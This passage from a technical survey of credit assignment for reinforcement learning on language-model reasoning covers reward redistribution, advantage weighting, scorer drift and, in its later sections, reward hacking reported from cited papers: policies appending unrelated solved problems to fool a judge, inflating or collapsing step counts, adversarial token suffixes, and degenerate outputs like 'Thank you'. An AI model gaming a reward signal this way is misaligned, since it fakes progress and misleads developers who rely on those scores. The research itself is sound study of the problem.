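Klassen also notes that learning would be easy if Φ were the value of the best possible policy. This doesn't carry over to text because the best possible policy could recover from any mistake and answer correctly. Its value is therefore 1 after almost any unfinished trace, so the potential would give no information about individual segments. The current policy's continuation value is more useful because that policy does not always recover. But this value changes during training, whereas the classical proof assumes a fixed potential.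 Bahrpeyma cites a 2012 extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time.

### Redistributing the outcome reward

Redistribution removes the reward from the end of the trace and divides it among the segments. In *RUDDER* (2019), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues set out when this leaves the best policy unchanged. They call two decision problems return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The best policy is then the same in both. The problems are strictly return-equivalent if each individual episode also has the same expected return in both.

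Splitting R into shares that add up to R gives strict equivalence. If the total could vary, the developer would add reward to some outputs and remove it from others, and the policy could gain by writing traces that receive a larger total. A learned scorer's shares rarely add up to R, so a program has to correct them. If they add up to 0.9 for an output that received 1, the program can add the missing 0.1 to the last segment, for example.

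Many splits have the right total, and some are much better for learning than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of future rewards is zero. Each step has then already received all the credit or blame it can expect. They prove that, for a given policy, this happens exactly when the expected reward for a step is the difference between two consecutive Q-values:

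expected share of step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

In text generation, Q for writing a segment is the continuation value after it, so segment k's optimal share is V(k) − V(k−1). The first segment has no predecessor, so it receives V(1). In the running example, s1 gets 0.20 and the other segments get the rewards in the table above, for a total of 1.00.

Except for that 0.20, this is the same as adding potential-based rewards with Φ equal to continuation value. Arjona-Medina and colleagues criticize potential-based shaping for keeping the original delayed reward, which can make learning very slow. The criticism holds for an arbitrary potential, but with exact continuation values the final shaping reward cancels the expected outcome reward, and the two approaches agree.

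RUDDER finds the shares by training a network to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions. Each step's share is the change in the prediction when the network reads that step. The network might base its prediction only on later steps, such as the final answer in a trace, and give earlier steps like s2 and s4 no credit. To prevent this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the steps themselves. It learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and it improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards were delayed. *RREDCoT* applies the same principle to segments of reasoning, using the language model's own probabilities instead of an extra network.

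Keeping the total reward fixed preserves the objective, but the policy may still learn slowly or not at all. Suppose a program assigns the whole reward to s1 once the outcome is known. The total is correct, but an algorithm that credits each segment with the rewards from that point on would give nothing to s2 or s4. Such algorithms usually ignore earlier rewards because later text cannot affect them, but here the reward on s1 depends on the outcome, which later text can affect.

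### Weighting the advantage

Weighting is easy to implement in GRPO because it only requires multiplying each token's advantage by a number. But it lacks the general guarantees that adding and redistributing have, and it can distort an update, as a simple example shows.

Suppose that a policy chooses between three actions with equal probability, and that they lead to success with chances 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the advantages are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. A scorer underrates the best action and gives it a weight of 0.2, while the others get 1. If the policy stores one adjustable score per action and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, a small update changes the probability of action a by

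Δπ(a) = (step size / 9) · (weighted advantage of a − mean weighted advantage)

The 9 comes from the three equal probabilities. The last two columns give the change in probability for a step size of 1.

| Chance of success | Advantage | Weight | Weighted advantage | Change without weights | Change with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.2 | +0.06 | +0.033 | +0.016 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.011 | +0.020 |
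| 0.2 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.044 | −0.036 |

Without weights, the best action gains probability three times as fast as the 0.7 action. With weights, the 0.7 action gains faster.

The policy still converges to the best action eventually, because positive weights never change the sign of an advantage, and the best action's advantage stays positive as long as the policy sometimes chooses anything else. Once the average success rate passes 0.7, the advantage of the 0.7 action becomes negative and its probability starts to fall. But if the policy had come to choose the 0.7 action almost every time, the best action's probability would recover at about a fifth of the normal speed. A language model also shares its parameters across many contexts and trains for a limited number of steps, so a real training run may stop before the distortion disappears.

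The distortion comes from giving different weights to alternatives at the same point. If all three actions had a weight of 0.2, the update would be smaller but point in the same direction. Next-token entropy gives all alternatives the same weight because it depends only on the text before the token. Masking scores and answer log-probability gains depend on what the policy wrote, so they can favour one alternative over a better one.

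#### Attribution-based credit assignment

*Pinpointing crucial steps* combines both kinds of weights in Attribution-based Contribution to Policy Optimization (ACPO). To cut the reasoning at transition words, ACPO selects from the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, requires a minimum distance between cuts, and moves each cut to a sentence boundary.

The attribution score C of a segment is the change it makes to the likelihood of the final answer under the policy being trained. The new advantage is

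A_final = A + α · A · C · w = A · (1 + α · C · w)

where A is the ordinary advantage of the whole output and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The factor w depends on entropy. In a correct output, w rises with entropy for segments whose C is above a threshold, which encourages the policy to keep exploring there, and falls with entropy for the rest.

Suppose α is 0.5, w is 1 and C is the plain gain in the reference answer's log-probability, calculated as before from the continuation values. In the correct output, the discovery in s2 and the correction in s4 each get an advantage of 1.55, the recheck keeps its advantage of 1 and the slip gets 0.65. This ranking is sensible, but training still reinforces the slip because its advantage is positive.

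In the wrong output that shares s1 to s3, A is −1. The same formula gives the discovery, s2, an advantage of −1.55 and the slip −0.65, so training discourages the discovery more strongly than the slip. Measuring C by the wrong answer that the policy gave would work better, because the slip makes that answer more likely and would receive more of the penalty. In wrong outputs, the entropy factor w falls as entropy rises. This is meant to discourage uncertain steps, but if C is positive, it makes their penalty smaller.

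Training has two stages. The second penalizes moving away from the policy the first stage produced, and multiplies each token's advantage by 1 plus the token's probability. This gives more weight to tokens to which the policy already gave high probability, whereas the probability mask in Segment Policy Optimization excludes them.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ACPO averaged 51.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for GRPO and 30.8% before training. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, where ACPO scored 34.2% and GRPO 23.3%. The paper describes its measure as the share of problems solved within eight responses, but ACPO's 34.2% does not correspond to a whole number of the 30 problems. Both scores match whole numbers of correct outputs out of 240, so they are probably averages over eight attempts at each problem. If so, ACPO produced 26 more correct outputs than GRPO.

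This gain is much larger than the one or two percentage points from the masking and gradient weights described earlier. However, it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the attribution score, because the paper doesn't test the parts of the method separately. ACPO also uses a curriculum that gives the model the opening of a successful solution for some hard problems, and this alone could help a great deal.

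### Good segments in failed traces

A failed trace often contains a lot of correct reasoning, and GRPO discourages all of it. Positive weights can reduce the blame on a good segment but cannot give it credit. Changes in continuation value can give it credit, because a change can be positive even when the final answer is wrong. In the wrong output that answers 4, for example, s2 still gets +0.40 and the slip gets −0.30, the same as in the correct output.

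Assigning credit this way only works if the policy sometimes succeeds. On a very hard problem, nearly every continuation fails, so the continuation value stays near zero across the whole trace and no segment gets any credit or blame. GRPO also learns nothing if every output in a group fails. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) assembled a training set of hard competition problems on which every output failed in more than 80% of groups at the start of training.

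Intervention training looks for a better step instead of scoring the existing ones. The policy receives its own failed trace along with a reference solution, checks each step and identifies the first mistake. It then writes one replacement step. The researchers discard replacements that contain the final answer. The method depends on the policy finding it easier to check a trace against a known solution than to solve the problem.

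A test of the idea used 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one correct continuation out of 32, depending on where the model continued from.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40 |
| Just before the first mistake | 31 |
| Just after the first mistake | 29 |
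| After the replacement step | 80 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 |

Judged by continuation value, the mistake looks almost harmless, because the policy did about as badly continuing from just before it as from just after it. Comparing the mistake with a good replacement shows how much a better step could have achieved. As noted earlier, a segment's value depends on the alternative it is compared with, and here the choice of alternative determines whether there is any signal to learn from.

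Yang and colleagues also report that the average success rate rose 22-fold, from 0.0713% to 1.56%. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the table, which lists 29 of 334 problems as solved at least once in 32 attempts. If each problem had one trace, the rate would be at least 0.27%. The increase from 29 solved problems to 80 is safer evidence.

#### Training on the replacements

The researchers then fine-tune the model on the text before the mistake followed by the replacement step. They keep only replacements that led to at least one correct answer in 32 continuations, which left 1,076 problems. For the wrong output in the running example, they would fine-tune the model on s1, s2 and a new s3 that gives the correct remainder of 100 divided by 4. This reinforces the discovery of the cycle instead of discouraging it. After fine-tuning, they train the model with ordinary GRPO.

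The choice of text to include made a large difference. The version described above solved 202 of 235 training problems at least once. Leaving out the text before the mistake reduced that number to 162, possibly because the model then wrote different openings that the replacements did not fit. Including the successful continuation after the replacement reduced it to 111. The researchers suggest that copying whole solutions narrows what the model explores.

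The next table compares training methods. The first column gives the average score across four sets of competition problems. In two of those sets, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training | Test problems (%) | Training problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| GRPO with hints from reference solutions | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then GRPO | 21.2 | 19.1 |
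| Fine-tuning on rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuning on replacement steps, then GRPO | 34.9 | 28.8 |

The method leads plain GRPO by 5.5 percentage points in the paper's average, which includes the training problems, and by 3.0 points on the test problems alone. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, it raised accuracy by almost 14 points over the untrained model, but plain GRPO raised it by nearly 12, and the test used only 40 problems.

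Fine-tuning directly on the reference solutions did worse on the test problems than no training at all, so access to those solutions does not explain the advantage by itself. The replacement steps are mostly under 200 tokens long, in outputs that average nearly 7,000, so almost all the text is the model's own. Yang and colleagues found that the model gave this text a higher probability than any of the alternatives they tried, and that fine-tuning on it disturbed the model's predictions less.

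Choosing the first error is a weaker part of the method. Yang and colleagues argue that a failed trace cannot succeed until its first error is corrected, but reasoning models sometimes correct their own errors. If a trace made an error in s3, corrected it in s4, and then failed because of a later error, the method would replace s3 and leave the later error untouched. The filter might not catch this, because a continuation from the new s3 might happen to avoid the later error.

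## How scores lose their meaning during training

Training with significance scores changes the policy that generates the traces, so a score that was accurate at the start may be wrong a few hundred updates later. The form of this scorer drift depends on where the score comes from. With a frozen scorer, such as a process reward model trained in advance, only the traces change, whereas a score computed from the policy's own probabilities changes with every update, even for identical text.

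### Drift in one training loop

In each round of training, the policy writes traces, a checker marks the answers, a scorer rates the segments and the algorithm updates the policy. Suppose many rounds raise the policy's chance of solving the running example from 0.20 to 0.70, partly because it detects errors more often. The table compares the same six segments under the early and later policies. The last two columns apply the penalty formula from SWAP, the method of Li and colleagues, with the same assumptions as before.

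| Segment | Value afterwards, early | Value afterwards, later | Change, early | Change, later | Penalty share, early | Penalty share, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.70 | | | | |
| s1, restatement | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| s2, cycle | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| s3, slip | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| s4, correction | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.60 | +0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
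| s5, conclusion | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.05 | +0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| s6, recheck | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

#### A frozen scorer

A frozen scorer that was perfect for the early policy would still give the correction in s4 a score of +0.60. The later policy recovers from the slip 80% of the time even without the correction, so the correction now adds only 0.15, and training gives it four times as much credit as it should.

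*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error of a scorer that predicts continuation values into two parts:

score − V_new = (score − V_old) + (V_old − V_new)

Here V_old is the continuation value under the policy that generated the scorer's training labels, and V_new is the value under the policy that now uses the scorer. In the example, the first part is zero, so all the error comes from the second. In real training the first part can grow too, because the policy starts to write text unlike the scorer's training data. In the paper's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, overestimation increased on unfamiliar problems. The experiments did not include traces from a policy that had trained against the scorer.

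Training against the scorer makes overestimation worse. Suppose the policy can write any of five segments with the same true value, and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The segment with the highest score is then overrated by about 0.12 on average. Training makes that segment more likely, so the scorer increasingly overrates the text the policy writes.

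Many algorithms add up the scores from each point to the end of the trace. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that this amplifies errors in step rewards. With 67 segments, independent errors of size e add up to about 8e, but errors in the same direction add up to 67e. Drift can easily produce errors in the same direction, for example if the scorer overrates every correction.

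When scores lose their meaning, the average score keeps rising while accuracy on test problems levels off or falls. Comparing the two curves can reveal the problem because the checker's marks don't depend on the scorer.

#### A score computed from the policy

Drift is harder to see in a score such as the answer log-probability gain. If a forced answer is correct as often as a full continuation, the plain gain for finding the cycle in s2 falls from 1.10 under the early policy to 0.25 under the later one, and the limit on the total best-so-far gain falls from 1.61 to 0.36.

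Part of this fall is correct, because finding the cycle adds less for a policy that usually succeeds without it. But the score would also fall if the policy had become more confident in the reference answer without getting better at reaching it. The gain alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

As the gains shrink, SWAP's penalty also becomes less targeted. The share that falls on s2 rises from 0.06 to 0.14, and no segment's share is now far from the even share of 0.17. Normalization can hide how much the gains have shrunk. SWAP divides step rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so, leaving aside the length penalty, the normalized rewards would stay the same if every gain shrank to a fifth of its size. Small random differences late in training can then have as much influence as large, meaningful ones did earlier.

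Continuation values freshly sampled from the current policy do not drift in this way. They change when the policy's chance of success changes, but they always estimate that chance.

### Overoptimization

Researchers studied the effects of training against a frozen scorer first for whole responses and later for reasoning steps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others to imitate it. When they optimized a policy against an imitation, both models' scores rose at first. With further optimization, the imitation's score kept rising while the stand-in's score fell, a pattern called overoptimization.

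*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) found the same pattern with step-level scores in interactive tasks. With a scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts, the process reward on validation data kept rising during training, while the success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping an ensemble would be harder to overoptimize. The scores from all of them rose together, so disagreement between them would not have revealed the problem.

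Changes in the form of the reasoning alone can distort scores. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered the structure of 4,687 reasoning chains without changing their final answers, and tested five step scorers on the results. They distinguish reward inflation from a loss of sensitivity to correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was most affected by a change they call step inflation, with an inflation rate of 47.6%. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so it would cancel inflation that raised every output in a group equally, but it could not restore a lost ability to tell good steps from bad ones. Because the alterations were deliberate, the test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

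### Updating the scorer during training

The obvious remedy is to retrain the scorer as the policy changes, but for most process reward models this would require new step labels throughout training. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* with a method called PRIME. PRIME gives each token the implicit score described earlier, which is β times the log-ratio of the scorer's probability to a reference model's. The token scores add up to r(output), and the scorer is trained with cross-entropy loss so that σ(r(output)) predicts the checker's mark. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of scorer, found that also training it on step labels did not improve it.

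PRIME starts the policy, the scorer and the reference as copies of the same model, so every token initially scores 0. In each round, the policy writes four outputs for each of 256 prompts, and the checker marks them. PRIME discards prompts that are too easy or too hard, scores the tokens in the remaining outputs, and uses the same outputs and their marks to update the scorer. A token's advantage combines the usual outcome advantage with the sum of the scores from that token onwards, after subtracting a baseline computed from the other outputs.

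The outcome labels constrain only the total score. With β at 0.05, the scorer predicts a 90% chance of a correct answer when the log-ratios sum to about 44. In a 900-token trace, it could reach this total by making every token about 5% more probable than the reference does, or by concentrating the difference in a few tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticizes the mismatch between training on complete outputs and scoring partial ones.

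#### Updated and frozen scorers compared

To test whether updating the scorer matters, Cui and colleagues first trained a scorer called EurusPRM on 500,000 extra responses from other models. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy twice, once with EurusPRM frozen and once while continuing to update it. In a third run, the updated scorer started from the policy's initial model, without being trained as a scorer first. During training, they measured how accurately the scorer classified correct outputs paired with wrong ones.

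The frozen scorer was accurate at first but gradually got worse, while the updated scorers improved. The paper plots these accuracies on a scale from 50% (chance) to 75% but does not give exact figures. Updating EurusPRM also led to a better policy than freezing it. The scorer that started from the same model as the policy gave the best results, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a closer match with the policy's text.

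This is direct evidence that a frozen scorer can become less accurate as the policy trains. However, the test measured accuracy on complete outputs, so it does not show whether the updated scores for individual segments were right.

After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training with outcome rewards alone and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. PRIME's average was 36.5% at step 160, so the size of the lead may depend on when training stops. A larger scorer did not help in tests with another 7-billion-parameter policy, where scorers of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

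Updating the scorer adds fairly little training time. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for outcome rewards alone, an increase of 28% (the paper reports 24%). Sampling continuations, as VinePPO does, also keeps scores current but takes much longer. In a 96-step comparison on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME took 1.22 hours and VinePPO took 13.94, with final validation accuracies of 18.8% and 18.4%, respectively.

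#### What updating leaves unsolved

Even an updated scorer may measure significance for an outdated policy. Cui and colleagues explain that the implicit score reflects what would happen if the reference model continued the trace. Their formula for the total score up to a given point is β · log E[exp(r(output)/β)], where E averages over the reference model's continuations. If correct outputs score 1 more than wrong ones and β is 0.05, successful continuations dominate this average. The score of segment k is then approximately

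β · log [V_ref(k) / V_ref(k−1)]

where V_ref is the continuation value under the reference model.

In the running example, the correction in s4 triples the early policy's chance of success, so it scores 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. With an ideal scorer, the score stays the same if the reference is fixed at the early policy, but falls to about 0.009 if the reference moves with the policy. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses the previous policy as the reference, which keeps the scores relevant to recent behaviour but makes scores from different stages hard to compare. Cui and colleagues tried both a fixed and a moving reference and found similar training rewards. The choice may matter little in practice, or the learned scores may be far from this ideal.

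Retraining can also lead the scorer to reward unhelpful patterns in the policy's outputs. The scorer learns to recognize any text that is more common in correct outputs, whether or not that text helps produce the answer. Wei, Shi and colleagues found that successful outputs repeated their answers more often than failed outputs for the same problem. A scorer retrained on such outputs could learn to reward the recheck in s6, even though the recheck does not raise the chance of success. More retraining would not correct the error as long as rechecks remained more common in correct outputs.

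The risk is greater when the policy also supplies the outcome labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward based on agreement among 16 of the policy's own solutions instead of the reference answer. Training initially went about as well as with true answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps because the policy had learned to give identical wrong answers, which received the maximum reward. PRIME's checker gives wrong answers a reward of 0 even when they are identical, which guards against this failure but not against wrong credit within correct outputs.

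### Circular evaluation

Researchers sometimes use the score that guided training as evidence that training worked. *Not All Tokens Matter*, for example, reports that the share of significant tokens rose from 71% to 75%, as measured by the same compression classifier that sets Bingo's length reward. The share would rise if the model deleted padding, but also if it reworded padding so that the classifier counted it as significant.

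A modest change in the classifier's errors could explain the whole increase. Before training, the classifier marked 71% of tokens as significant. If its precision and recall were the same as on the hand-labelled sample (80% and 92%), about 62% of tokens were truly significant, and it wrongly marked 37% of the insignificant ones. If that error rate rose to 48% after training, the measured share would reach 75% with no change in the true share. There is no evidence that this happened, but the reported increase doesn't rule it out. Labelling new samples from both the trained and untrained policies could show whether it did.

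SWAP has a related problem. Li and colleagues found higher gains per segment after training, but training had changed both the traces and the policy that computed the gains. They could separate the two effects by scoring the old and new traces with both the old and new policies. Suppose that the average gain rose from 0.05 to 0.08, and that the new policy gave the old traces an average of 0.07. Two-thirds of the rise would then come from the change in the policy used for scoring. This comparison needs only forced answers at the existing cuts, so it takes little compute. But it would still use the same definition of significance, so it could not show that high-gain segments help the policy succeed.

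Benchmark accuracy and length are calculated without the significance scores, so using them for evaluation isn't circular. However, they can't show that the scores identified the right segments.

### Independent checks

Sampling fresh continuations is the most direct check described earlier, and it can detect drift if researchers sample from the current policy at several points in training. Checking 50 segments, with 32 completions from the start and 32 from the end of each, takes 3,200 completions, about as many outputs as PRIME samples in three training steps. Repeating this every 50 steps would add about 6% more samples. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported this kind of check on PPO's value function throughout training. The *RREDCoT* comparison used traces from one fixed model, so it did not measure drift.

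Deletion tests take less compute because the policy only has to answer from a shortened trace. To detect drift, researchers would repeat the test on new traces at several points in training, removing either the lowest-scoring segments or random segments of the same total length. If the scores remain useful, removing low-scoring segments should continue to harm the answers less than removing random ones. With 100 traces and five versions of each, a check requires 500 short answers. The deletion tests described earlier, by Zhao and colleagues and by Li, Bai and colleagues, supported their scores for particular models but did not track those scores through training.

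A held-out scorer, which never contributes to the reward, needs only one pass over each trace after it is trained. It is useful only if its mistakes differ from those of the scorer used in training. The ensemble in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* did not meet this condition, so a held-out scorer should be trained on different kinds of labels as well as different examples.

Human audits are slow and expensive. At two minutes per segment, one person would need more than two hours to check a 67-segment trace. *Not All Tokens Matter* reports hand labels for 100 samples, so a small audit is feasible. To test for drift, readers should label traces from before and after training without knowing which are which. They can look for errors, repetition and empty wording, but Levy and colleagues' experiment suggests they would be poor judges of which segments influenced the policy.

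*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge step scorers by their effect on policy learning. This is the most relevant test for a developer, but it also takes the most compute, because each comparison requires another training run. Sampled continuations and deletion tests can show much sooner that a scorer has stopped tracking the policy, while there is still time to replace it.

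## How a policy exploits a segment scorer

Drift can make a score wrong even if the policy gains nothing from the error. Once the score enters the reward, training also makes high-scoring text more likely, whether or not that text helps the policy reach the answer. Exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. The policy only has to sample text that scores higher than it should, and it doesn't need any intention to cheat.

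### Paying for recovery from an avoidable error

Suppose a developer rewards every rise in continuation value and ignores the falls. In the running example, the value rises by 0.40 when s2 finds the cycle, by 0.60 when s4 corrects the slip and by 0.05 when s5 concludes, so the trace earns 1.05. A trace that goes straight from 0.20 to 0.95 earns only 0.75. The extra 0.30 is the size of the fall at s3. Under this rule, every fall that the policy later reverses adds its full size to the reward.

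The table compares this rule with two alternatives. The last column is for the wrong output that shares s1 to s3 but answers 4, which makes that output's value 0.

| Rule | Trace with the slip | Direct trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for rises, ignore falls | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Pay for rises, charge for falls | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Pay only for a new best value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

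Both alternatives remove the reward for erring and recovering. Only charging for falls also takes back the credit when the trace fails.

How long the exploit would last depends on where the values come from. If the policy learned to make the slip deliberately and always correct it, its true chance of success would no longer fall at s3. Values estimated from freshly sampled completions would reflect this, so the extra reward would disappear. A frozen scorer would still show a fall and a rise. Forced-answer values would too, because the policy would answer wrongly if it had to stop straight after the slip. With the forced-answer probabilities used earlier, a reward that ignores falls would be 3.39 for the trace with the slip and 1.60 for a direct one.

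### Writing for the judge

*ScalePRM* documents several exploits that appeared in training. It trained 14-billion-parameter judges of mathematical solutions and used them to reward a 7-billion-parameter policy. One judge gave only a verdict on the whole solution, another also marked each step, and a third explained each mark before giving it.

At first, the reward was only the judge's verdict, with no rules about output format. With the two judges that marked steps, the average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero. Training with the verdict-only judge went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed as well.

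The policy had learned to append a different problem that it could solve to its answer. One question asked how many minutes a walk would take, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and repeated the multiplication, and the judge gave the output the maximum reward.

The remedy was a set of format rules under which an output earned nothing unless it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. With these rules, training with the judge that explained its marks led to an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training with a checker and reference answers. An exploitable judge can therefore still be useful if the developer finds and blocks the exploit.

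#### More steps, or only one

The format rules didn't prevent exploits that involved the step tags. The policy wrapped each step in these tags, so it controlled where each step began and ended. The table shows three ways the researchers used the tags and what the policy did in each case.

| Design | Use of the step marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step-augmented reward | 0.4 × share of steps marked correct + 0.6 × verdict | More and more steps |
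| Selective advantage | Sets the advantage to 0 for correct steps in failed outputs and wrong steps in successful ones | More and more steps |
| Global step reward | +1/K or −1/K for each of K steps, with a weight of 20% | A single step |

The first design rewards the policy for splitting correct steps. If the judge approves the answer in the running example and marks only s3 as wrong, the share of correct steps is 5/6 and the reward is 0.93. Splitting each of the five correct steps into four raises the share to 20/21 and the reward to 0.98, with no change in the reasoning. In one example, the policy solved a problem in 19 reasoning steps at training step 80 and in 39 at training step 270, with the same correct answer. This design had the lowest accuracy of the four the researchers compared.

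Selective advantage failed because the judge became less accurate on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. Nearly every step in a successful output therefore kept its positive advantage, while nearly every step in a failed one did not receive the negative advantage. As a result, training reinforced long correct solutions but barely discouraged long incorrect ones. This design still reached the highest accuracy of the four, 44.0% on three benchmarks, presumably in a version with a penalty on the number of steps. *ScalePRM* mentions such penalties but does not define them.

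The policy learned to put everything into one step because the global step reward subtracts the average step reward from each step's reward. Suppose the average is 0.1. Six correct steps earn 1/6 each, and after the subtraction they total 6 × (1/6 − 0.1) = 0.4. The same solution inside a single pair of tags earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

### Three tests of open process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested published process reward models under increasing pressure. The Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success after each step, so the paper used the last step's score. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detects the first error, so the paper used the lowest score of any step.

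The first test measured how scores changed when existing solutions and their questions were altered. A good scorer's scores should stay the same when only the wording changes and shift sharply when a change makes the reasoning invalid. The table gives the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
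| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording barely affected either model's scores, but Skywork often failed to penalize the unfounded assumption. Qwen penalized many solutions with this assumption heavily and others hardly at all, a variation its average doesn't show. Removing the question also had little effect on either model's scores. Some solutions restate enough of the problem to make this reasonable, but it also suggests that the scores depend heavily on how a solution reads by itself.

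Next, the researchers used gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With the smaller Skywork model, appending 100 tokens raised the average score of eight solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average for eight solutions to other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were typically connectors such as "Therefore" and formatting tokens. The attack had only a small effect on the larger Skywork model and failed on Qwen. These results show that such an attack is possible, but they cover too few solutions to show how common the weakness is.

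Finally, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on competition problems with the scores as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy's whole output had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a search for the first error finds nothing to penalize.

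Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork model had rewarded. The average score was 0.25 for the untrained policy, 0.64 for the trained one and 0.47 for the rephrased solutions. Rephrasing therefore removed 43% of the gain from training. This is surprising because rephrasing hardly mattered in the first test. A scorer can apparently be insensitive to wording in ordinary text and still reward particular wording once a policy has trained against it.

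The test was harsh because a policy this small can solve almost none of these problems, so there was little real progress to reward. A stronger policy might improve for longer before it started exploiting the scorer.

### Why sums fail and what the minimum changes

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up step rewards from each point to the end of the trace is the main cause of exploitation. They trained a process reward model on human labels and replaced the sum with a minimum, in a method called PURE. Let w be the step with the lowest reward. The return from step t is

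Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In practice, they approximate this by multiplying each reward by a weight and summing as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

When the temperature T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest reward.

One example from training has nine steps and a wrong answer. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out with several mistakes. The planning steps have high rewards, so summing gives them returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. Training on these returns would strongly reinforce the planning steps and discourage the attempt to solve the problem. The weighted version at T = 1 makes every return negative, from −0.05 to −0.32, and the first wrong step gets the largest reduction.

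In full training runs with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, summing the segment scores led to a collapse at step 25, even in a version that also used a checker on some problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When training used the minimum segment score and no checker, the best saved version of the model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training with a checker alone. Training with the minimum also matched the checker-only accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many steps.

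Taking the minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. At step 270 of the run without a checker, the process reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, and this eventually happened in every such run. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening cannot depend on whether a solution follows. For much the same reason, Qwen's scorer rewarded an empty promise to solve the problem. Taking the minimum gives no reward for padding, but it can still give a high reward to an output with almost no content.

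Cheng and colleagues also observed the collapse to a single step and attribute it to a baseline that penalizes outputs with more steps. Calculating the baseline over tokens removed the problem.

The most effective remedy tested was to supply reference answers for a tenth of the problems and add a checker's reward on those. Training then remained stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. Most of the gain over the run without a checker came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four differed by less than a point. The combination also led with two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

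Taking the minimum suits correctness scores better than significance scores. Suppose a scorer gives every correct segment in the running example +0.9 and the slip −0.5. If the scores are summed, s1 receives 4.0, and each further recheck would add another 0.9. Taking the minimum instead gives −0.5 to s1, s2 and s3, and 0 to the rest. That is sensible if one false step invalidates a proof, but this trace recovers and reaches the right answer. The discovery in s2 gets the same blame as the slip, and the correction in s4 gets no credit. If the scores measured significance, the lowest would probably belong to a harmless restatement, and the whole return would depend on it.

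### Defences and the failures they leave

#### Paying only for correct answers

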